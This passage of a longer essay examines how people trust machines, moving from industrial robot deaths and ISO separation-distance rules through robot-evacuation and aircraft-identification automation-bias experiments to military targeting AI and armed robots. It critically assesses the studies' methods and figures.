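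They also compared his death with the four that other writers had described in Japan. All five men were experienced and trained, and had gone in to fix something they thought was wrong. The robots struck them from behind and pushed or crushed them against other equipment. Five deaths are too few to show how common this pattern is, and nobody counted the times workers went in and came out unharmed. But those uneventful visits may explain why experience did not protect the men. By the earlier formula for clean records, a worker who has gone in 100 times without harm can rule out only a risk above about 3% per visit, though he will probably feel much safer than that.

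The victim had nicknamed his robot "Robby". Sanderson and colleagues suggest that a worker who treats a robot as a teammate may pay less attention to safety. The nickname is weak evidence for this, since people also name their cars, but it does suggest that he was not very afraid of the robot.

### What a fence does for trust

An interlock connects a gate to the robot's power or controls, so that opening the gate stops the robot. With a complete fence and an interlocked gate, workers' safety does not depend on the robot detecting them or on its program being correct. They need to trust only the fence and the interlock, which are much simpler than the robot, and they can test the interlock by opening the gate and checking that the robot stops. Hardly any of the Patriot crews' problems with calibrating trust arise here, because the fence protects workers even if they are completely wrong about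 the robot.

Sanderson and colleagues recommended a fence around the whole workstation, with the control panels outside it. If the hazard was great enough, they suggested a six-foot chain-link fence. Ropes, railings and painted lines only warn people, but Sanderson and colleagues still proposed painting the robot's full range of motion on the floor. This might have shown the Michigan operator that the back of the machine could reach him.

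They did not think fences were enough, because people climb over them. One of the Japanese victims died when a colleague started a welding robot without knowing that he was inside the fence. A gate switch would not have prevented this if the gate had been closed behind him. He would have needed a way to keep the robot off until he came out, such as a lock that only he had the key to.

Some work has to be done inside the fence around a robot. Of 36 robot accidents that injured Swedish workers, 14 happened in normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or setting up. A fence protects repairers and programmers least, because they may need to work close to the robot while it has power. Sanderson and colleagues advised programmers to run the robot slowly and to know every point where it could crush them.

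### Working without the fence

Fences also prevent people and robots from working on a task together. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, gave this as a reason for its technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016. A robot can repeat a movement precisely without tiring, while a person is better at imprecise tasks, such as fitting a part that isn't quite where it should be. If the robot has to stop whenever someone enters, many tasks that need both can't be automated.

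The 2011 robot standard listed four ways for a robot and a person to share a space. The robot can stop and stay still while the person is there, or the person can guide it by hand. The robot can keep a minimum distance from the person and stop if the person comes closer, which is called speed and separation monitoring. It can also be allowed to touch the person if its power and force are too low to cause injury.

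Limiting a robot's force is the most direct way to prevent a death like the one in Michigan. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes between a blow that lets the body recoil and contact that clamps part of the body against something. The Michigan operator died from clamping, which worsened as the robot kept pushing to complete its programmed movement. By then, one American manufacturer had developed a system that reversed a robot when it met an unexpected obstacle.

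Without a fence, the worker has to trust much more of the machine. With separation monitoring, he depends on a sensor to detect him, software to calculate his distance, and brakes to stop the arm in time. He can't check most of this by looking.

### How far away the robot must stop

ISO defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. The formula in ISO/TS 15066, as set out in Fraunhofer's *User Manual* (2021) for a tool that plans robot workplaces, is

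S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C is the intrusion distance, which is how far someone can reach past a sensor before it detects them. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022) calculated the distance for a small robot arm with a camera above it. They assumed that a person walks towards the robot at 1,600 millimetres a second, the speed given in another ISO standard, while the robot moves at 500. The system takes 0.0283 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds to stop. If the arm slows evenly, it averages half its starting speed while braking.

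| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result (mm) |
|---|---|---:|
| Person's movement | 1,600 × (0.0283 + 0.4) | 685 |
| Robot's movement before braking | 500 × 0.0283 | 14 |
| Robot's movement while braking | 500 × 0.4 ÷ 2 | 100 |
| Total without allowances | | 799 |

They rounded this to 800 millimetres. The person's movement accounts for 86% of it, so the robot's stopping time matters more than its speed. If the arm moved at half the speed but still took 0.4 seconds to stop, the distance would fall only to about 740 millimetres. If it also stopped in half the time, about 400 millimetres would be enough.

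Amaya-Mejía and colleagues left out the last three terms because they considered the intrusion allowance irrelevant to an overhead camera and the position errors negligible. These terms can be large in other workplaces. Fraunhofer's manual shows a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything crossing it, with an intrusion allowance of 200 millimetres. Adding that allowance would raise the distance in the example to a metre.

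The more serious problem is that Amaya-Mejía and colleagues measured distance from the robot's base, whereas ISO measures it from the nearest hazardous moving part. They stopped the robot when a person came within 800 millimetres of the base, but with its gripper the arm can reach 663 millimetres from the base. A person at the boundary could therefore be only 137 millimetres from the gripper, a distance he would cover in 0.086 seconds at walking speed. The researchers point out that this is longer than the robot's reaction time, but the robot would only have begun to brake by then and would need 0.4 seconds to stop. Their robot never reached that far in its routine, but if it did, the boundary would have to be nearly 1.5 metres from the base.

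The formula also assumes that the sensor finds the person. In a test on 900 frames of video, the camera system correctly placed people in the zone closest to the robot 91.5% of the time. Most misses were failures to detect anyone at all, rather than people placed in the wrong zone. If the misses are scattered single frames, the system may detect the person a moment later, and a tracking program helps fill the gaps. But if the camera keeps missing someone, such as a crouching worker, no separation distance will protect them.

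A faster robot can have a shorter separation distance if it stops sooner. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example in which a larger arm moves at 5 metres a second, reacts in 0.004 seconds and stops in another 0.1 seconds. The separation distance is 236 millimetres, before any allowance for intrusion or for errors in the person's position. That figure looks too low because it includes a stopping distance of only 50 millimetres, while an arm that brakes evenly from 5 metres a second travels 250 millimetres in 0.1 seconds. Using 250 millimetres would bring the total to about 436 millimetres. A worker standing next to such a robot cannot tell which figure its installer used.

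### The 2025 revision

ISO revised its main robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares it with the 2011 edition. Most of ISO/TS 15066, formerly a separate supplement, is now part of the standard that companies follow when they install robots. Separation monitoring has its own section, and a binding annex contains the formulas for the separation distance. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reported that new American and Canadian versions were in progress.

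The revision also drops the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be collaborative, and that includes the arm, tool, workpiece and program. This correction is useful because a robot that is safe to touch when its gripper is empty may not be safe when it is holding sharp-edged sheet metal. A worker who trusts an arm because it is sold as collaborative has not considered the dangers from the rest of the application.

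For robots that may touch people, the standard now limits pressure and force on 29 regions of the body, and installers have to measure the actual contact. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a new test of the maximum force that one class of robots can exert. With separation monitoring, the instructions have to include the robot's stopping distances and the number of people the system can handle. More people can slow the robot's reaction. In tests by Amaya-Mejía and colleagues, the average time to react to people moving between the two outer zones rose from 36 milliseconds with one person to 54 with two. If the robot took that long to react before a stop, the separation distance for two people would be about 850 millimetres.

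Other changes address the risk that someone could weaken the protection by changing a number in the software, which can't happen with a fence. Hartmann and colleagues describe new requirements to protect safety settings from unauthorised changes and to assess the risk of cyberattacks. The standard also defines a restart interlock. The camera-controlled robot could resume work once the operator had left, so it might also restart if the system stopped detecting him while he was still there.

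### Fear near a moving arm

A robot can keep the required distance and still frighten a nearby worker. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* includes in operator safety protection from psychological harm caused by threatening movements of the robot's arm. It cites a survey by Lasota and colleagues that lists consideration of psychological factors as one of four approaches to safe work with robots, along with control, motion planning and prediction.

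The separation formula has no term for fear or for the robot's weight. Two robots with the same speed and stopping time need the same distance, even if one can bruise a worker and the other can kill him. He may well be more afraid of the heavy one, and this is rational even if both are equally likely to fail to stop, because the heavy one would injure him more severely.

A robot's predictability may also affect the worker. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues built three modes for their robot. In the first, the arm stops whenever someone enters the inner zone. In the second, it slows down, and stops only if the person comes within 200 millimetres of its wrist or elbow. In the third, it slows to a tenth of its normal speed and finds a path around the person. A worker can quickly learn the first rule, but in the third mode the arm's next movement depends on where the software estimates he is, so that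 mode could be more unsettling even though the arm is slower.

Their experiments used only the first mode and measured whether the system assigned people to the right zone and how quickly the robot reacted and stopped. They did not test this prediction about fear. To test it, researchers would have to vary speed, distance and warning separately while workers did the same job in each condition, so that physical effort stayed the same. They could record skin conductance and heart rate and ask the workers how afraid they were. Virtual reality would make the study safer, but the workers would know that the arm could not hurt them.

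The study would also have to last for weeks to show whether fear fades. If it fades because workers have learned the robot's movements and seen it stop reliably, they are calibrating their trust. But familiarity alone can also reduce fear, and would do so just as fast beside a robot with a faulty sensor. Researchers could tell the two apart by changing how well the robot stops and checking whether the workers notice.

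In a 1984 investigation, Sanderson and colleagues visited a plant about a month after a worker died in an accident there. They found workers who seemed eager to learn about robots and operate them. Both workers and union representatives thought the company needed robots to compete with foreign manufacturers. These are impressions from interviews, and employees who believe their jobs depend on a machine may not admit that it scares them. But if the impressions are right, even a colleague's death had not made the workers reluctant to use robots. Sanderson and colleagues warned supervisors that operators used to automated work may become bored or overconfident and lose concern for their own safety.

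### When comfort grows faster than protection

Early injury figures can't show how dangerous today's shared workplaces are, because they come from robots of the 1970s and early 1980s. Sweden had one accident for every 40 robots in 1977, and one American car company reported 16 non-fatal accidents in about 24 years. The American figure can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many robots the company had each year. Even a current rate per robot would be misleading, because removing a fence can greatly increase the time people spend within a robot's reach. Injuries per hour of exposure would be a fairer measure.

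Suppose, for illustration, that a robot's sensor fails to detect one approach in a million. A worker who walks up to the robot 200 times a day, 250 days a year, makes 50,000 approaches a year, so he has an annual chance of about 5% of being missed at least once. He could easily work beside it for ten years without a failure and conclude that it always detects him. In a company with 100 such workers, sensors with this failure rate would miss someone about five times a year. Not every miss would cause an injury, but if the company recorded the misses, it would have evidence of a danger that most of its workers had never experienced.

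The objection to fenceless robots is stronger than a complaint about carelessness, because what a worker has seen may give him good reason to feel comfortable, and he may still underestimate the risk. Putting every robot back behind a fence would avoid this problem, but it would also give up the work that people and robots do well together, and it would not protect the repairers who have to go inside the fence.

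Protection can also decline without any visible change. If brake wear increased the small arm's stopping time from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, the required distance would grow from 800 to about 1,170 millimetres. The sensor would still trigger the stop at 800 millimetres, and on an ordinary day the worker would see the arm halt well before it reached him. Somebody would have to measure the stopping time again to discover the lost margin.

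## Following a machine's advice in danger

A factory robot can injure a worker whatever he thinks of it, but a machine that only gives advice does harm through people, who may follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. Researchers can study advice more safely than a moving robot arm, because they can give people bad advice on purpose and record how they respond. But they have to make participants believe they are in danger, or ask them to imagine it.

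### A robot in a smoky corridor

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot they had reason to doubt. Each participant first followed an "emergency guide robot" to a meeting room and filled in a questionnaire. The robot led half of the 26 participants straight there, but with the other half it went into the wrong room and circled before finding the right one. The researchers then released artificial smoke in the corridor, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards a back exit. They could go that way or leave by the marked door they had come in through.

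All 26 participants followed the robot. The researchers had expected those who had seen it get lost to ignore it. In smaller follow-up trials, they made the robot's failures more obvious. In one, it pointed to a dark room with furniture in the doorway, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" in the emergency, according to *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a reposted university press release. They noted that in earlier computer simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. The smoke and alarm may explain the difference, but so may the presence of a real robot. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to repeat the test in the building without the smoke and alarm.

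Not everyone who followed the robot necessarily trusted it too much. Finding a meeting room and pointing to an exit are different functions, and the smoke was in the corridor that led to the familiar door. Someone who didn't know about the back exit could reasonably have walked away from the smoke. The people who followed the robot's directions to the dark room are harder to defend, because they could see the furniture in the way.

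The result also can't show that the robot's earlier mistakes had no effect on trust. They may have lowered trust, but not enough to change which of two exits people chose. Only 13 people saw the mistakes, so the earlier calculation for clean records rules out only refusal rates above about 21%. Even if one person in six would refuse to follow such a robot, an experiment of this size could miss it.

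The staged danger also limits the findings. Participants knew they had come to the building for a study, and some may have followed the robot because it was obviously part of it. In a real fire, people would also respond to heat, other occupants and perhaps a firefighter, any of which could make them more or less likely to follow a robot. The choice of exit measures reliance on the robot but not fear. Robinette was cautious about the causes of this reliance, and *In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016) quotes him as saying, "We don't know why people trust or don't trust machines."

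The US Air Force's research office helped pay for the research, according to Georgia Tech, where the team worked. The team imagined groups of robots in high-rise buildings directing people to the exits. If nearly everyone follows such robots, one error in their shared map could send hundreds of people the wrong way. Ayanna Howard, one of the researchers, argued that robots should be able to reduce people's trust in them when that trust would be harmful. For example, a robot that has lost track of its position could stop pointing and tell people to follow the exit signs.

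### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Following advice about a target, unlike advice about an exit, may mean killing someone else. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested such advice on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They had a guide to wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a second opinion and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training"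 or was still being tested, and whether the advice was correct.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They reasoned that beginners often become overconfident, while complete novices are wary and experts know its limits. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score from 0 to 1. In their statistical model, people with the lowest score had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those with the highest score.

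The curve has the predicted shape, but its downward part is based on few people. In the raw averages, switching peaked near the mean score of about 0.22. The model's published coefficients put the peak at about 0.42, and more than three quarters of respondents scored below that. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI technology correctly. Across the range where most people scored, the model mainly shows that those who knew more about AI changed their answers more often.

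Changing an answer also isn't necessarily automation bias. The curve includes both people who dropped a wrong answer after correct advice, which is a good use of the machine, and people who dropped a right answer after wrong advice. A separate analysis of accuracy found that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the algorithm's advice better, and their accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. So the better-informed people differed in how well they chose between good and bad advice, which the switching rate alone can't show.

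People with above-average trust in AI changed their answers more often when the algorithm had been extensively tested, but testing made little difference to those with below-average trust. If this holds for military operators, giving test results to someone who distrusts AI in general may do little to calibrate their trust.

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public by arguing that relatively junior personnel do this kind of identification, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. But participants got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice identifications right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who can hardly do a task have little reason to prefer their own answer to a second opinion. Trained operators would presumably start with better answers, so they would have more to lose by following bad advice but also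 better grounds for rejecting it.

### The same test at West Point

In 2025 the same researchers and a colleague gave the test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---:|---:|
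| Average score for trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested source | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer after advice from a source still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as members of the public did. The difference remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores. In that analysis, which covered only trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The result undermines the earlier assumption that members of the public would do the task much as soldiers do.

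It also makes the curve less useful for predicting what troops will do. The cadets' average AI background was 0.41, on a slightly different weighting of the same questions. In the model for the public, switching peaked at almost exactly that level, yet the cadets switched much less than the public. In the combined analysis, AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and teaching about AI made the cadets more discerning, which is plausible, but the study did not test it. West Point selects its students, so they may have been better at such tasks before they arrived. The public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets also volunteered for a little course credit, and 293 of the 529 the researchers contacted did not complete the survey. To find out whether training caused the difference,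 researchers would have to test cadets before and after a course and compare them with similar cadets who had not yet taken it.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. But the trial counts suggest that much of the 45% came from rounds in which the person's first answer already agreed with the machine's correct advice, so there was nothing to change. The percentages are based on 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, about the number expected if every easier round with AI advice was included. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. The 45% figure is therefore weak evidence that soldiers undertrust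 AI.

Their historical example of algorithm aversion is also wrong. They write that Aegis correctly identified Iran Air 655 as an airliner and that the crew of the Vincennes rejected this, but Aegis did not identify aircraft types.

The cadets' response to the adviser's testing is the best evidence that their trust was partly calibrated. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for a less-tested one, whether the adviser was human or AI, while the public responded almost equally to both levels of testing. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser would usually be sensible in a real unit. In the experiment, though, the cadets were responding only to a claim about testing, which had no connection with whether the advice was correct because the researchers set that at random.

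### When a robot's assessment doesn't fit the scene

The picture tests gave people no reason to be afraid. In another experiment, which came somewhat closer to danger, 118 American students played a soldier checking a city route for threats before a convoy arrived. They watched 24 animated street scenes, some calm and others with broken windows, smoke and angry crowds. After about 20 seconds, an unseen robot partner sent a message classifying the scene as safe or threatening.

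Half the students had a robot that seemed to rely on physical measurements, such as traces of chemicals or the shape of a metal object. The other half had one that seemed to read people's emotions and intentions from cues such as breathing and posture. The students then rated how confident they were in the robot's assessment and how likely they would be to act on its recommendations.

Trust depended mostly on whether the robot's report matched what the students could see. On a scale from one to five, they rated their trust at about 4 when the robot called a calm street safe or a violent one threatening, and about 2.5 when it contradicted the scene. The researchers considered this broadly rational, since people were combining the robot's message with other evidence. Doubting a robot that calls a riot safe is reasonable, but a robot is most useful when it detects something a person can't, such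 as a bomb in a quiet street, and its report will then seem wrong. When a robot reported a threat in a calm scene, the students trusted the one with physical sensors somewhat more than the other.

The evidence on disagreement is limited. The robot contradicted the scene only once among the eight calmest scenes and once among the eight most dangerous, so the lowest ratings depend heavily on two examples. The students also never learned whether the robot had been right, so their ratings can't show whether their trust was calibrated.

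Students who had said beforehand that they would be willing to rely on a robot partner had more trust in the robot that read emotions (a correlation of 0.44), but the same answers hardly predicted trust in the robot with physical sensors (0.07). People may fall back on their general attitudes when they have no good way to judge what a machine claims to do, and a claim to have found hostile intent is harder to judge than a claim to have found a chemical.

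The students reported more anxiety in the dangerous scenes, an average of 2.6 out of five, than in the calm ones, where the average was 1.6. But anxious students did not trust the robot noticeably more or less than calm students did. This is one of the few studies of advice to measure anxiety, and its results don't support the idea that fear makes people rely too heavily on a machine or reject it. However, the students' fear was mild, and nobody playing the game expected to be hurt.

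### What American officers say they would trust

Paul Lushenko, a lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College in Pennsylvania, surveyed officers there and at the Navy's war college in Rhode Island in October 2023. He asked what would make them trust a machine. The military draws its generals and admirals from such officers. Lushenko describes the results in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

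Each officer read nine short descriptions of a new AI-enhanced military technology in an imagined war with a powerful adversary. Lushenko randomly varied nine characteristics, including whether the technology killed people, how much humans supervised it, how precise it was and how many civilians would die. After each description, the officers rated their trust in working with the technology from one to five. Because the characteristics varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one affected trust.

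Officers trusted the technology more when it collected intelligence than when it carried out strikes, when a human supervised it, and when it rarely misidentified targets. Their trust fell sharply for machines that killed without supervision. They also trusted machines more when they protected friendly troops, spared civilians, contributed to the mission, and were used in compliance with international law. The effect of legal oversight persisted even when officers read that China or Russia was adopting similar weapons.

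One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. Accuracy and precision can differ widely if precision means the share of alerts that are correct. The invented air-defence system described earlier would easily reach 95% accuracy, but it would fall well short of 95% precision where missiles were rare, because half of its alerts there were false. An officer setting such a threshold needs to ask for precision, measured where the weapon will operate.

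Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, providing more than 800 ratings. This makes the estimates steadier than one rating per officer would, but the group is still small, and Lushenko describes it as a convenience sample. It does not represent the Army and Navy or the enlisted soldiers who operate most weapons.

In November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. They were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to work with machines that misidentified more targets, particularly when the machines contributed most to the mission. The difference may be due to age, or to the senior officers' experience of war or of military technology that failed to work as promised.

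### Saying and doing

These surveys measure officers' willingness to work with a hypothetical machine, but not whether they would notice a real machine's mistake. The West Point experiment is more informative because the cadets both answered questions about AI and used its advice.

The cadets' average trust score was almost the same as the public's, although they followed wrong advice less than half as often. In the combined sample, people's attitudes to AI did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. The two groups differed more in their answers to individual questions than in their total scores. On balance, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets slightly disagreed. The cadets were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. These two attitudes can cancel out in a single score, so the score would be little help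 to a commander choosing people to supervise a machine.

The survey also didn't measure whether the human supervision officers preferred would catch a machine's errors. In the easier rounds at West Point, cadets rejected most of the wrong advice because they could compare the picture with their guide. The hardest rounds hid one of the three features completely, and Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their analysis of automation bias because participants couldn't check the answer. An officer who approves a target using only data the machine has selected may be in a similar position. He formally supervises the machine, and his presence may make other people trust it more, but he can do little to correct it.

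The evacuation experiment gives another reason for caution about stated trust. Many participants would probably have said beforehand that they would not follow a robot that had just got lost. A survey of officers might likewise overstate how demanding they would be when an alarm was sounding. It could also understate how demanding they would be, because soldiers train for emergencies and the students in the experiment had not. Researchers could test this by asking officers to set their conditions for trusting a system, then giving them that system in a stressful exercise with some planned errors.

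### Targeting advice in the war with Iran

By 2026 the US military was using AI advice on a large scale in war. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing a March 2026 Bloomberg report, write that US Central Command used it extensively in the war with Iran. It reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes, where this had once taken hours or days. Kahn and colleagues describe AI support as a key part of how American forces attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short time.

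This is reasonable evidence that Maven was in use and made targeting faster, but not that it chose the targets by itself or that officers approved them without checking. To judge those claims, outsiders would need to know how many of the system's suggestions officers rejected, how long they spent on each one, what other evidence they had, and how many approved targets turned out to be wrong. None of these figures would be enough alone, because a high rejection rate, for example, could mean that officers were careful or that the system was poor.

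Early reports alleged that Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, suggested people as targets and that human operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this account of the operators' work is probably wrong. Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before an attack.

If they are right, automation bias in individual operators was not the main problem. An operator who accepts targets at a given level of confidence is following the organisation's rule. If the level is too low, training him to be more sceptical will have little effect unless he is also allowed to refuse. Kahn and colleagues make the same general point about procedures that require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The commander has chosen the threshold in the earlier formula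 for firing, and in doing so has judged how much the death of a wrongly identified person counts.

Faster work leaves less time for checking, even when everyone wants to check. Before 2026, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If the two groups handled the same number of targets in the same time, each target would receive about a hundredth of the human working time. This reduction is harmless if the machine has taken over only routine work, such as moving data between screens, but dangerous if people had used some of those hours to notice errors, such as a target listed as a barracks that was no longer one.

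In US Air Force trials in 2025, two companies' AI systems gave more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battle problems within an hour, according to ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI*. A commander who spent ten seconds on each of the about 300 plans for a single problem would need 50 minutes. In practice, the commander would look at a few that the software had ranked highly, and so would rely on the ranking more than on any single plan. The total doesn't show how many of the plans would have worked.

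### Winning airmen's trust in AI agents

The Air Force now wants its people to work with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with less direction than earlier software needed. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with these agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort is a doubtful goal, since people can be comfortable with a machine that does not deserve their trust. It would be more useful to ask whether each measure helps airmen tell when an agent is wrong.

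One approach is to start with narrow tasks. Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the service's battle-network programmes, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people still have a fairly good intuition of what the results of such tasks should look like. Operators can therefore second-guess the machine, since they have some independent knowledge to compare with its advice, as the cadets did in the easier rounds. This protection weakens as the tasks grow, and operators probably already can't check the 300 solutions to a single battle problem this way.

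Joe Chapa, the service's director of innovation, wants to build trust through leadership, culture and risk management, not only through technical transparency, because AI systems become harder to explain as they become more powerful, MeriTalk reports. His concern about explanations is reasonable, since few operators could follow the workings of a large neural network. But the Army also built trust in Patriot through its culture, and crews learned to believe a system that was sometimes wrong. Of Chapa's three methods, only risk management necessarily depends on how the machine performs.

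The Air Force's June 2026 plan would also establish a baseline of AI literacy across the force, according to *DAF Issues New Workforce Plan to Build AI-Ready Force* (Collins, 2026). If Horowitz and Kahn's curve applied to airmen, a short introduction could make novices rely on AI more before they knew enough to recognise its mistakes. The cadets' results make this less worrying, and the curve compares different people at one time, so it can't show how a course would change any one person. Still, the Air Force could check for this effect cheaply by giving airmen good and bad advice before and after the course.

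Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and maintains the service's equipment, has published a more detailed plan. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* reports that the plan calls for measures of how trustworthy data and models are. The command will first list its AI uses and skills gaps, then assign responsibilities, train people, and promote approved AI tools more widely. It must meet the criteria for each phase before starting the next. This order should help if the training covers the tools' failures.

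The command's documents call the technology "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. No experiment described here tested the effect of that name. But the cadets relied more on an adviser when they read that it had been extensively tested, even though its advice was no better. A name that implies superhuman ability could have a similar effect on an airman who has no test results to look at.

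Operators also have to deal with agents whose advice and actions are right but surprising. A test pilot argues in War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises* that existing manuals teach aircrews to treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, even though an agent may have found a better way to do the job. He wants a new manual that estimates risk from how hard a task is for the agent and accounts for how much attention the operator can spare. The students in the street simulation would have needed something similar, since they trusted the robot least when it disagreed with what they saw.

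Operators have the least attention to spare when defending a base against a mass drone attack, where they may have only seconds for each target. At the September 2026 panel that Barrett covered, Michael Hiatt of the weapons company Epirus argued that the officer in charge worries less about the cost of each shot than about running out of interceptors. A directed-energy weapon, which uses no interceptors, would remove that worry and make it easier to decide to fire. A needless shot at a bird or a piece of debris would also matter much less. But firing on a friendly helicopter would be just as serious a mistake as before, and the officer would have one less reason to hesitate.

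## Soldiers beside armed robots and under drones

The officers in Lushenko's survey rated weapons they had only read about. In 2007 the US Army sent three small robots called SWORDS to Iraq, each armed with a machine gun. A soldier drove each of these non-autonomous robots and fired its gun by remote control, so the people nearby depended on the gun moving only when the operator moved it.

### The gun that moved

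In 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, said at a robotics conference that the gun on a SWORDS robot had moved when it wasn't supposed to. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) described this as robots trying to aim at their own side. The magazine National Defense reported more soberly that the turret had moved without a command, but the gun had never fired by itself. Even so, Fahey said, "everybody lost confidence in it".

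Popular Mechanics had reported that the Army pulled the robots off the battlefield almost at once. *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) reports that both the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, and the Army's programme manager denied this. According to Gizmodo, Foster-Miller called the story "an urban legend". Popular Mechanics later also corrected the timing of the unintended movements, which had happened in testing before the Army certified the robots as safe in 2006, not among troops in Iraq.

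The robots stayed in Iraq but did little there. One man told National Defense that if a mobile weapon couldn't move around, the Army might as well put the gun on a tripod. He also described a circular problem in which the Army had not worked out tactics for armed robots and couldn't do so until it had enough of them to train with. Fahey blamed technical concerns for the halt, so it is hard to know how much the moving turret mattered. The press stories can't have caused the halt, because Fahey was already explaining it when they appeared.

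A soldier who knew only that the gun had moved would have had reason to be afraid. A turret that turns without a command is less dangerous than a gun that fires without one, but it suggests that other controls may fail too. If engineers had fixed the faults before 2007, the fear outlasted much of the danger. Soldiers had little chance to discover this, because the three robots rarely did anything and so couldn't build much of a track record. But the word "everybody" came from a manager, and it doesn't show how the soldiers beside the robots felt.

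### Attachment to bomb-disposal robots

Bomb-disposal teams also use remote-controlled robots, but these go towards the danger while the soldiers stay back. For her doctoral dissertation, *The Quiet Professional* (2013), Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US bomb-disposal personnel, 22 men and one woman. Many gave their robots names or genders. When an explosion destroyed a robot, they were usually angry at losing an important tool, but some were also sad. In PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013), Carpenter said that soldiers might add "poor little guy" or mention a funeral.

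The best-known story of a robot funeral comes from a Reddit user, not from her interviews. Audra Schroeder quotes him in the Daily Dot as saying that soldiers at Taji in Iraq had given a destroyed robot medals and a 21-gun salute. He was describing infantrymen he had worked with, so the story is second-hand and isn't evidence about bomb-disposal teams.

Carpenter's interviewees were fully willing to send robots into minefields, even robots they had named after wives and girlfriends, according to The Christian Science Monitor. They told her that attachment did not affect their performance. The University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* reports that Carpenter wondered whether it might, especially when operators felt that the robot was an extension of themselves. Her interviews can't settle this because they recorded what operators said, not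 how long operators hesitated before risking a robot.

Attachment is also different from trust. An operator can be fond of a robot that often breaks down and still know exactly what it can't do. The factory worker in Michigan who called his robot Robby worked within reach of its arm, so any carelessness caused by fondness could kill him. A bomb-disposal operator works at a distance from his robot, and when it fails he usually either loses it or has to approach the bomb himself.

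### What is autonomous in the drones over Ukraine

Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine face first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that pilots steer using video from an onboard camera. These drones drop munitions or fly into their targets and explode. Adevărul's *Sindromul „cerului sfâșiat”. Cum remodelează dronele psihicul militarilor*, a Romanian article based on a Ukrainian one, cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia planned to build 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026.

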